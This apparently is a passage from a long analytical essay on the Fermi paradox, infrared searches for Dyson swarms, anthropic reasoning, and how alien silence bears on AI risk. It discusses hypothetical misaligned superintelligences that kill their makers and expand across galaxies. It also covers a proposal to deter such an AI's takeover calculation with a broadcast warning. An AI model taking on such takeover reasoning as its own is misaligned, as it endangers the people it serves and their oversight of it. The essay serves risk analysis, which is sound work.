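*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) includes the motion of the stars in its model of galactic settlement. Stars drift past each other at about 30 kilometres per second, so a settled star eventually carries its colony into any gap, and no gap can stall continuing expansion for the lifetime of the galaxy. In the cases plotted, a settlement front crossed the galaxy within 300 million years even if ships moved no faster than 30 kilometres per second, which is about the speed of today's interplanetary probes.

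They get gaps in a different way, by letting settlements die. Let T_s be the average lifetime of a settlement and T_l the average time it needs to found a new one. When births and deaths balance, the share of suitable systems that are occupied is

X = 1 − T_l/T_s.

If settlements die before they can found another, the fraction of systems that are settled, X, is zero. If they last much longer than the time they need to found another, T_l, X is close to 1. Between these extremes, an inhabited galaxy always has some vacant systems. T_l can be very long if suitable worlds are rare, because a settlement has to wait for one to drift within range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call this the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which a planet that looks habitable turns out to be impossible to settle.

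Suppose that 3 per cent of systems are suitable, ships can travel 10 light years and settlements last a million years. In one model of how settlements spread, a settlement then waits about 350,000 years for a suitable system to come within range, and about 65 per cent of suitable systems are occupied at any time. The estimated chance that the Earth would go unvisited for a million years is about one in ten. Earlier visits may have left no surviving trace, because a settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended 4 billion years ago would almost certainly have vanished from the geological record.

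The same formula gives a very different result for machines that need only rock and starlight. If they could use every system, each system would have about ten other usable ones within 10 light years instead of 0.3, so the machines wouldn't have to wait for stars to move closer. With 100 years to build a probe and the same million-year lifetime, they would occupy about 99.9 per cent of systems. Earth would have practically no chance of going a million years without a visit. Traces of earlier visits would also remain, since if an AI had dismantled Mercury, the planet would still be missing.

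Gap models could explain how we overlooked a galaxy of living settlers, but they do little to explain why we haven't noticed an AI that takes whatever it finds. Expanders might also have deliberately skipped the solar system because it has life, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that other stars should then be full of detectable technology.

### Searches for waste heat

A civilisation that uses a star's energy must give off heat, even if it sends no radio signals. A swarm of collectors at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star would be at about room temperature and glow in the infrared, at wavelengths near 10 micrometres. The star would look too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

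The largest search of other galaxies for this glow is the Ĝ survey, which Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues published in 2015. They used NASA's WISE infrared telescope to examine about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 glowed brightly enough that the share could be above half. Dust warmed by newborn stars produces the same glow, so it could explain those 50 galaxies without aliens.

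Finding none in 100,000 galaxies implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such galaxies have almost all of their starlight in use. The limit is much weaker for an expander that uses a tenth of the light, because its galaxy would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary dusty one. The sample also covers only about one in 4 million galaxies in the observable universe.

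Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for the same glow around individual stars in our own galaxy. They combined data from three sky surveys on 5 million stars and found seven candidates, all small red stars. They ruled out the natural explanations they considered, such as discs of warm debris, but a dusty galaxy far behind each star could still have been supplying the infrared light.

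*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) soon gave grounds for that worry. It reports radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, about 4.9, 0.4 and 5.0 arcseconds from the stars. (The full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across.) Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, then examined the source near G in detail. They found that it was the active core of a distant galaxy, and they detected no radio waves from the star itself.

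In July 2026, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) extended the check to nine candidates, including some found after the original seven. Candidates B and C have significant contamination from background objects. The evidence of contamination is suggestive for A and marginal for E, F, H and J, while D and I show no obvious contamination. D and I therefore remain unexplained, but this falls far short of showing that anyone built something there. Settling such cases requires better images, and Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, have observed two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope.

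If all seven original candidates were false alarms and the search would have recognised every swarm, fewer than about 0.6 stars per million would have one. That still allows about 150,000 swarms among the Milky Way's 250 billion stars. The limit is useful for assessing civilisations that build one swarm and stop. The ordinary night sky is already stronger evidence against an AI that takes every star it reaches, since such an AI would not have stopped at 150,000.

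### Why a fast expander would be hard to see

All of this evidence comes from a place where someone was alive to collect it. Expanding AIs might have taken 1 per cent of space or 99.9 per cent. Either way, every species that evolves naturally does so on an untouched world, so we can't infer how much they have taken from the fact that we live on one. Kipping makes this point using the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Under that assumption, he says, our mere existence has little bearing on how much of space is taken.

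We could learn more by looking outward, because an expander's light might have reached us before its probes. How likely this is depends on the expander's speed. Light emitted at a given date in the past has had time to reach us from anywhere within some distance R, while a frontier moving at a fraction v of light speed has had time to reach us only from within v × R. Anyone here can see only expanders that began between those two distances, in a shell that contains 1 − v³ of the sphere's volume.

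Hanson's work on grabby aliens also relies on the fact that the faster civilisations expand, the fewer places there are from which anyone can see them coming. Suppose an expander moved at 90 per cent of light speed and we saw its first activity today, 3 billion light years away. By Olson's geometry, its frontier would have travelled for 3 billion years and covered 2.7 billion of those light years before we could see anything. It would reach us a little over 300 million years from now.

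The formula from the earlier growing-spheres model shows what an empty sky would mean if expanders had already taken half of space.

| Frontier speed (share of light speed) | Share of the sphere in which an expander would be visible | Average number visible | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | About 690 | Practically zero |
| 50% | 87.5% | 4.9 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 49% | 0.7 | 52% |
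| 90% | 27% | 0.3 | 77% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.02 | 98% |

*For a universe that is half taken, if astronomers could recognise every expander whose light has reached us.*

An empty sky would nearly rule out a universe half full of slow expanders, but it would barely count against a universe half full of very fast ones. The figures for how many expanders we should see are slightly too high, because they include some that would have started in territory that others had already taken. More importantly, nobody knows what share of distant expanders today's telescopes would have recognised. The Ĝ survey covered 100,000 galaxies relatively close to us, and it was unlikely to catch a fast frontier, which would be that close only briefly before it reached us.

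### What our own existence might add

Some philosophers think we can infer more from our existence than the self-sampling assumption allows. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as though we were randomly selected from all possible observers. This means we should weight each theory by the number of observers it predicts in exactly our situation.

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, applies this to expanders. Let X be the average number of frontiers that would have reached a given place by now, as in the earlier model. He starts from near-total ignorance, with every power of ten for the rate of new expanders equally likely. Two effects then change the weights:

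- A higher rate of expanders implies more civilisations like ours, because every expander presumably passed through a stage like ours. The weight rises in proportion to X.
- A higher rate also leaves less untouched space in which civilisations like ours could arise. The weight falls as e^(−X).

Treating every power of ten for X as equally likely gives a starting weight proportional to 1/X, which cancels the first effect. X then has a probability density of e^(−X) and an average of 1. For a given X, the average number of visible expanders is X × (1/v³ − 1). Averaging over X gives an expected number of 1/v³ − 1 and a chance of 1 − v³ that at least one is visible.

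If frontiers move at half the speed of light, we should expect about seven visible expanders and an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one. The chance of at least one is better than even for any frontier speed below about 80 per cent of light speed. At half the speed of light, a survey covering only 35 per cent of the sky would still have a 71 per cent chance of including one.

These predictions are very definite given how little data they rest on, and Olson considers the SIA the weakest part of his argument. In a well-known thought experiment that shows why, a "presumptuous philosopher" is so sure the universe must contain many observers that he keeps betting on it even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. In Olson's case, applying the SIA narrows the uncertainty in a rate from perhaps a hundred powers of ten to about three, without using any astronomical observations.

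Kipping uses the same reasoning to argue that expanding machines probably exist. The number of observers like us is proportional to X × e^(−X), which is highest when X is 1 and about 63 per cent of space is taken. He adds that without such machines the SIA would favour a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the absence of visible aliens. Something must keep the number of visible civilisations down, and machines that spread and displace everyone else would have that effect. He acknowledges other possible explanations, such as that civilisations are numerous but hard to see because they usually die young.

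Kipping's fine-tuning argument is that for our region to have stayed untouched, expansion must begin extremely rarely, at a rate of around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years. He compares this rate to the cosmological constant, the quantity in Einstein's equations that can represent dark energy. The constant also seems far smaller than physicists would expect, and it must be small for life to exist. If there are many universes with different rates, observers will find themselves only in those where the rate is low enough.

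However, the rate could be small without being tuned, because it is a product of many factors, including the chance that life begins at all, and any of them could be tiny. If every power of ten from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ were equally likely, the chance of a value below 10⁻²⁰ would be about 80 per cent. On that view, we should expect an untouched galaxy, and we don't need other universes to explain it.

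*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) examines what the SIA implies for our own prospects. Let q be the chance that a civilisation at our stage will expand across the universe, and v the highest practical speed of expansion. Someone who accepts the SIA should divide the probability of each value of q by q, divide the probability of each value of v by v³, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

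The adjustment favours lower values of q and of speed because they leave more untouched space for civilisations like ours. If you thought q was equally likely to be 50 per cent or 0.5 per cent, you should be 99 per cent sure of the lower value after the adjustment, because it is a hundred times smaller. The effect on speed is even stronger. If 10 and 90 per cent of light speed seemed equally likely, you should become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed.

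A thorough search that found no expanders would completely cancel the adjustment to the expansion speed v but leave the adjustment to q unchanged. Low speeds leave room for many expanders, which should be visible, so finding none is evidence against low speeds. A low q only means there are more civilisations like ours for each one that expands, and we can't learn how many others failed by counting expanders.

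The change to q applies equally to every independent danger that all civilisations must face, so Olson and Ord conclude that we should raise our estimate of near-term extinction risk. Grace similarly argued in 2010 that the self-indication assumption and the absence of visible aliens together suggest a filter ahead of us.

But this adjustment makes a runaway AI that conquers the universe less likely, because an AI that kills its makers and then spreads counts as a successful expansion in a model of who fills space. Human expansion also becomes less likely, and futures in which nothing from Earth spreads become more likely. Those include ones where an AI kills everyone and then stops, and ones where people live on contentedly at home.

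Olson and Ord suggest testing the SIA's reasoning against progress in interstellar spacecraft. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to develop tiny interstellar craft, aims for 20 per cent of light speed. If much faster craft began to look practical, the SIA's prediction about speed would look wrong, and its prediction about extinction would lose credibility too. The test is fair, but engineers would need many decades to carry it out at the relevant speeds.

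### Can AI be the Great Filter?

Garrett proposes that we see no aliens because each civilisation's own AI ends it within 100 to 200 years of the civilisation becoming detectable. He expects AI to arrive before space settlement because AI depends mostly on computing, while settling other planets requires overcoming limits of energy, materials and human bodies.

His formula, N ≈ 0.01 × L, gives one or two civilisations at a time. The 0.01 comes from multiplying 0.1 for the three astronomical factors in the Drake equation by 0.1 for the three biological and technological factors. He says the second 0.1 is highly optimistic.

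A civilisation lifetime of 150 years is consistent with the failure of radio searches, but so is almost any other lifetime, so we can't use that failure to judge whether civilisations are short-lived. A search of 10,000 stars covers one in every 25 million stars in the galaxy. If civilisations lasted 100 million years instead of 150 years, Garrett's formula would put a million of them in the galaxy at once, and such a search would still have only about a 4 per cent chance of including one.

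The absence of visible expansion is much more informative, and it is a problem for Garrett's explanation. An AI that killed its makers would remain after them, and he acknowledges that it could spread across space more easily than they could. The death of a civilisation therefore doesn't explain why we see no expansion, since the AI that killed it might expand instead. Olson argues that even if every alien species consisted of monks with no worldly ambitions, accidents with superintelligent AI might still be among the largest visible phenomena in the universe.

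A related reply is that a filter that strikes after a civilisation has built self-replicating probes is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, according to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025). Wiley explains that the probes can continue their mission after the society that sent them has died. He expects such probes within about 200 to 500 years of a civilisation's technological rise, so Garrett's AI would have to destroy the civilisation before then. That is possible, but the probes also need capable AI, so a civilisation would have to build an AI good enough to destroy it without anyone, including the AI, using similar technology to leave.

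Those who think alien civilizations are destroyed by their own AIs can answer that such an AI might stop running without people, like Dougan's machines, or stay at home, like Popov's rational AI. Either outcome could easily happen with one civilization's AI.

But they explain the silence only if one of them happens nearly every time. Garrett's estimate implies about 100 million civilisations in the galaxy so far. For there to be even a 50 per cent chance that none of them led to an expansion, whether by surviving makers or by their AI, the chance per civilisation would have to be below about 1 in 140 million.

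Garrett's estimate would also be too low if a small share of civilisations survived without leaving home. If just 1 per cent avoided disaster and lasted 10 million years, the average lifetime would be about 100,000 years, and the galaxy would contain about 1,000 civilisations instead of one or two. The average number of such survivors would stay below one only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 civilisations avoided disaster. Failure that consistent would need a common cause, perhaps that every AI able to defeat its makers is too unstable to survive them, but nobody has found such a cause.

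Alternatively, civilisations may be rare to begin with. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer much lower values for the last three factors. If these multiplied to one in a billion instead of one in ten, the galaxy would have produced about one civilisation in its whole history. The silence would then need no further explanation, such as a Great Filter made of AI. If civilisations are common, AI could explain the silence only by stopping almost all of them.

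This is a good argument against AI as the explanation for the absence of visible aliens, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. AI could kill nine out of ten civilisations without being the Great Filter if something else made civilisations rare. The absence of visible aliens also isn't evidence that AIs usually kill their makers. It counts equally against AIs that kill their makers and then expand through the galaxy, and against civilisations that build safe AI and then expand.

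### The past and the future

The most secure conclusion is that no aggressive expander has reached the solar system, and probably none began in the Milky Way more than a few million years ago. Slow expanders can't be common in the part of the universe we can see, unless they are hard to recognise. Fast ones could be on their way, and we would have little or no warning.

Space could still fill up later even if a perfect search found nobody today. Olson calculates that, if the SIA holds, expanders would eventually take about 95 per cent of space on average after such a result with frontiers moving at half of light speed, and about 14 per cent at 10 per cent of light speed. Expanders could be rare today and still fill most of space later, because they and those still to come have billions of years left to grow. Without the SIA, the empty sky is equally compatible with a future in which nobody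 ever expands.

The absence of visible aliens is even weaker evidence about what an AI from Earth would do. It limits how often expansion begins, which is the number of civilisations multiplied by the chance that each produces an expander. That rate could be low because AIs almost never spread, or because there have been almost no civilisations to build them. If humanity is the first technological civilisation in its part of the universe, the sky would look as it does now even if every superintelligence were certain to expand.

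## What the scenario changes in decisions about AI risk

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A virus that killed everyone would meet this definition, and so would a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone and then spread across a billion galaxies. The definition gives no basis for treating the AI as worse than the virus.

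The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition of existential catastrophe shouldn't depend on where life is, because physical location has no moral importance in itself. On her view, the Earth becoming uninhabitable would not be an existential catastrophe if humans had settled other planets and lived well there. The same principle suggests that a thinking species a billion light years away matters as much as one here.

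If such species count, the virus and the AI are very different disasters. A pandemic would leave every other civilisation unharmed, and it might not end thinking life on Earth for good. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* points out that the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. If a new technological species took 100 million years to evolve, only about 2 per cent of the galaxies now within reach would have moved out of reach by then, at the rate Ord gives. An expanding AI could prevent that species from evolving, along with many others elsewhere.

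### The replacement argument

Counting other civilisations also makes some human extinctions less costly. If others would eventually settle the space that humanity would have settled, a pandemic on Earth loses less of the future than it seems to. Lukas Finnveden, who worked this out in detail, writes the expected value of humanity's future in space as

s × p × (v − q × a).

- s is the amount of space that a civilisation from Earth would reach before anyone else.
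- p is the chance that humanity survives long enough to settle it.
- v is the value of each unit of space that humanity settles.
- q is the share of that space that others would eventually take if nothing from Earth expanded.
- a is the value of each unit that others settle.

To estimate s and q, Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, starts with about 17 quadrillion planets from which a civilisation travelling at 80 per cent of light speed could have reached the Milky Way by now. None did, so expanders must be very rare. He also applies the self-indication assumption, which favours universes where civilisations like ours are common. The absence of arrivals and this assumption together give a median chance of about 4 in 10¹⁷ that a given planet produces an expander. Multiplying by the number of planets gives 0.68 expected arrivals by now, almost the same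 as the median of 0.69 that Olson's calculation implies under the same assumption.

Finnveden then simulated how civilisations would spread until 60 billion years after the Big Bang. On average, expanders from Earth were the first to reach only 5 per cent of the space within their range. Without them, others would eventually have taken 64 per cent of that space, and the rest would have stayed empty. When he varied his assumptions about planets, speeds and evolution, that share ranged from about 49 to 81 per cent. He has little confidence in his exact figure for how rare expanders are, but he thinks q is probably between 30 and 95 per cent.

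If q is 0.64 and other civilisations are as valuable as ours, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone saves 36 per cent as much of the future as it would if nobody else could use the space. If they are half as valuable, the figure is 68 per cent. If they do as much harm as humanity does good, it is 164 per cent, because human settlement would also keep them out. This adjustment does not apply to preventing a takeover by an expanding AI that creates nothing of value, because the AI would occupy the space and keep other civilisations from using it. If all civilisations are equally valuable, the AI destroys about 2.8 times as much of the future as the pandemic (1/0.36).

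That ratio is an average over very different possible universes. In the example below, humanity can reach 100 units of space. Each unit is worth the same whichever civilization settles it, but the AI takes whatever humanity would have taken and makes it worthless.

| Other expanders | Units that Earth reaches first (s) | Share others would take later (q) | Loss from a pandemic | Loss from an expanding AI |
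|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 100 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Sparse | 60 | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| Common | 0.5 | Nearly 100% | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

*The row for common expanders uses Finnveden's result for his median rate. The other figures are illustrative.*

If no other species expand through space, the future there is the same whichever disaster kills humanity. If such species are common, almost all of the AI's damage falls on them, but they lose little because they already hold nearly all the territory. The AI does the most extra harm, compared with other disasters, when these species are sparse, because it then takes a large territory that they would have used. The table leaves out species that never expand. A pandemic on Earth would not affect them, but an AI might kill all those in its territory.

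The main dispute is over how much weight each row deserves. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that others are absent, which is within the range that *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives for the observable universe, and a 25 per cent chance for each of the other rows. The expected loss is then about 57.5 units from the pandemic and 65 from the AI, which makes the AI only 13 per cent worse.

The answer also depends on which decision theory is right. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* finds the replacement argument mostly wrong, because humanity has the most to gain or lose in an otherwise empty universe. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice indicates about the choices of others who reason in the same way. A vast universe where civilisations are common would contain many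 exact copies of humanity making the same decision, so this case matters more. On that view, others would recover about 84 per cent of what humanity lost, or 64 per cent on Finnveden's more conservative figures. At 84 per cent, an expanding AI would be about six times as bad as a pandemic.

These ratios assume that the other expanders would do something of value with their territory. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of them were AIs that had killed their makers and created nothing of value. With q at 0.64, a pandemic on Earth would then lose about 94 per cent of what humanity would have achieved, because few of the expanders that replaced us would achieve anything worthwhile. An AI from Earth would also do less extra harm, since most of the space it took would otherwise have gone to similar AIs. The replacement argument is therefore weakest if the many-AIs route is close to the truth.

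### Should Earth send a warning?

If an AI from Earth might threaten other civilisations, people could try to warn them. In *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (November 2025), James Miller and Alexey Turchin proposed using existing transmitters, such as NASA's Deep Space Network, to tell other civilisations not to run or build anything described in a message from Earth until they had checked that no malicious AI controlled the planet.

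The warning is meant to protect listeners from harmful signals. Miller and Turchin discuss the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. If its inhabitants ignored the AI's signals, the AI would have to send ships. At 90 per cent of light speed, the ships would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning, which might be long enough to prepare a defence. At 99 per cent, the same calculation gives only about 25,000 years.

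The warning is also meant to influence the AI. If the warning slowed the AI's expansion, the AI would gain less from taking over Earth. The senders would also ask aliens to treat any AI according to how it had treated its makers, which would give the AI a selfish reason to keep people alive. Because the broadcast would go to distant stars, the AI could not quickly find out whether anyone had heard it, and a reply from Andromeda would take five million years.

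Some commenters doubted that anyone could receive the signal. One asked whether a receiver in Andromeda would have to be as large as a solar system. Someone replied that advanced civilisations would have larger receivers, but nobody worked out how large.

The radar at the Arecibo observatory, which collapsed in 2020, was as bright along its beam as a transmitter sending about 20 trillion watts in all directions. By a rough calculation, a receiver in Andromeda with 20 kelvin of noise would need a collecting area of about 100,000 square kilometres to pick up one bit per second from it. A single dish of that area would be about 350 kilometres across, which is far beyond human engineering but much smaller than a solar system. A message of a million bits would take about 12 days, and the aliens would have to be looking in the right direction at the time.

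Nobody knows where to aim the message, either. Miller and Turchin suggest clusters of Sun-like stars in Andromeda, partly because they expect nearby aliens to know about us already. The recipients would also have to understand the message. It might use CosmicOS, an artificial language designed for any civilisation with physics and computing. When one commenter asked whether physicists who had never seen CosmicOS had managed to decipher it, nobody knew of a test. Turchin has argued for starting with simple pictures, encoded like an old television signal.

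Timing is a more serious problem. A commenter pointed out that only a civilisation at roughly our stage would benefit from the broadcast, since a younger one has no radio and an older one has probably dealt with superintelligence already. If that stage lasts 200 years and a civilisation survives for a million, the chance of catching it at that stage is 1 in 5,000. Older civilisations that have been watching the Earth would learn nothing new.

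Defenders of the proposal reply that the warning is mainly meant for the AI on Earth. They compare it to shouting from a window that there is an intruder in the room, when neither you nor the intruder knows whether the police are outside.

The warning helps only if the AI's decision is close. The AI in the earlier example, which wanted unlimited computing power, would attempt a takeover if its chance of success was slightly above one in a billion. If the warning halved the value of a takeover, the AI would need a chance of about two in a billion. An AI with modest goals might not care about reaching other galaxies at all. The warning could deter only an AI that wanted distant resources but was nearly satisfied without them. Another commenter suggested that the warning might make the AI hurry instead.

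Sending the warning would also have drawbacks. If people later built a safe AI, aliens might distrust everything it sent. A private group with a transmitter could also send the message without asking anyone, and Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* raises the question of whether any one group should speak for the whole species.

### If the dangerous AI is someone else's

An expanding AI from another world could also reach Earth. The economist Wim Naudé thinks people have neglected this danger. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he reasons that if AI development on Earth is typical, any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be a superintelligence. Even if humanity learned to align its own AI, it would have no obvious way to align an alien one.

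He gives two reasons to expect such an AI to be dangerous. One is the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. It holds that civilisations can't be sure of each other's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly become powerful, so the safest policy is to hide and to destroy anyone you find. The other is competition for resources. A civilisation that doesn't settle its surroundings may lose them to one that does, so even a peaceful civilisation has a reason to expand.

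Naudé illustrates the dark forest with a game in which Earth either broadcasts or stays silent. If Earth broadcasts, a nearby civilisation can reply, stay silent or destroy Earth. Destroying Earth earns that civilisation a positive score because it removes a possible future threat, while replying or staying silent scores zero. The civilisation would therefore destroy Earth, so Earth does best by staying silent.

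This result depends almost entirely on the scores. In the model, the neighbour gains no points for trade or knowledge and loses none for striking, although Naudé notes that an attack could reveal the attacker's position. If a peaceful exchange were worth more to the neighbour than removing the threat, it would reply. Naudé calls his paper a thought experiment and acknowledges that he may be attributing human motives to machines.

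His policy conclusions include maintaining radio silence and doing more research on the Fermi paradox, but also speeding up AI development so that humanity can defend itself. An opinion piece in Scientific American expresses a similar hope that our AI systems will outsmart the aliens'.

Naudé's own timescale undermines the case for developing AI quickly. He cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. If an arrival were equally likely in each of the next billion years, delaying AI by a century would increase the risk from an alien AI by about 1 in 10 million. Rushing would be a mistake if it increased the chance of a fatal AI accident on Earth by more than that. An alien AI might arrive sooner, but if it had a head start of millions of years, a few decades of faster research would hardly narrow the gap. Naudé's argument supports eventually developing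 a safe superintelligence, even if doing so takes a century longer.

The safest way to listen for aliens is to study their messages without running or building anything they describe. Miller and Turchin consider an exception, based on an argument by Paul Christiano. If people expected their own AI to kill them, a message from aliens who had solved that problem might be their only hope. But if we had a 90 per cent chance of surviving our own AI, building what the message described and handing control to it would improve our odds only if the sender was more than 90 per cent likely to be friendly. That much trust would be hard to justify, because senders who want to spread copies of themselves have the most reason to broadcast such instructions.

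The case for sending a warning depends on whether hostile aliens or AI is the greater danger. One participant in the discussion said that broadcasting is risky if aliens are near and dangerous AI is impossible, but much less risky if superintelligence is coming soon and aliens are far away. Miller and Turchin add that the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so silence wouldn't hide us from anyone able to attack. This weakens the case for radio silence, but it isn't evidence that a warning would help.

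### How much the wider claim adds

The human stakes already justify most precautions. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A government that wouldn't act to save them is unlikely to act to protect alien species nobody has detected. The measures are also the same whether or not the danger extends beyond Earth: testing AI systems, securing them against theft, and slowing down when tests go badly.

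The wider claim could affect how people divide money between risks. Suppose the same sum could lower the chance of extinction by 2 in 10,000 if spent on pandemics, or by 1 in 10,000 if spent on AI. Someone who counts only human lives should choose pandemics. Someone who accepts Finnveden's estimate and values all civilisations equally should choose AI, because extinction from AI would destroy 2.8 times as much of the future as extinction from a pandemic. But estimates of the risk itself differ by more than that factor. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Better evidence about the danger on Earth would therefore usually help more with such a choice than better evidence about aliens.

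Concern for other species matters most when it conflicts with human interests, for example if an obedient AI made its owners rich by stripping inhabited planets. Human survival gives no reason to forbid this, so rules to protect other worlds would have to be based on the value of the life there. People could build such machines before settling those rules, but it would be unwise to launch them first.

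Very large stakes can also distort decisions. Miller and Turchin say that releasing an expanding AI could be "trillions of times worse" than anything humans have done. In the comments, a defender of broadcasting the warning argued that even a very small chance of its helping might justify the tiny cost. But a very small chance that the broadcast would attract an attacker justifies silence by the same reasoning. Without evidence about which chance is larger, multiplying either by trillions doesn't help anyone decide whether to broadcast.

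Miller and Turchin accept that their proposal would seem strange to most people and could damage the credibility of AI safety work. One commenter wanted polls of the public, astronomers and congressional staff before anyone went ahead with it. That seems sensible, because campaigners who talk about saving life in Andromeda could lose people who would have backed AI testing laws for their own safety.
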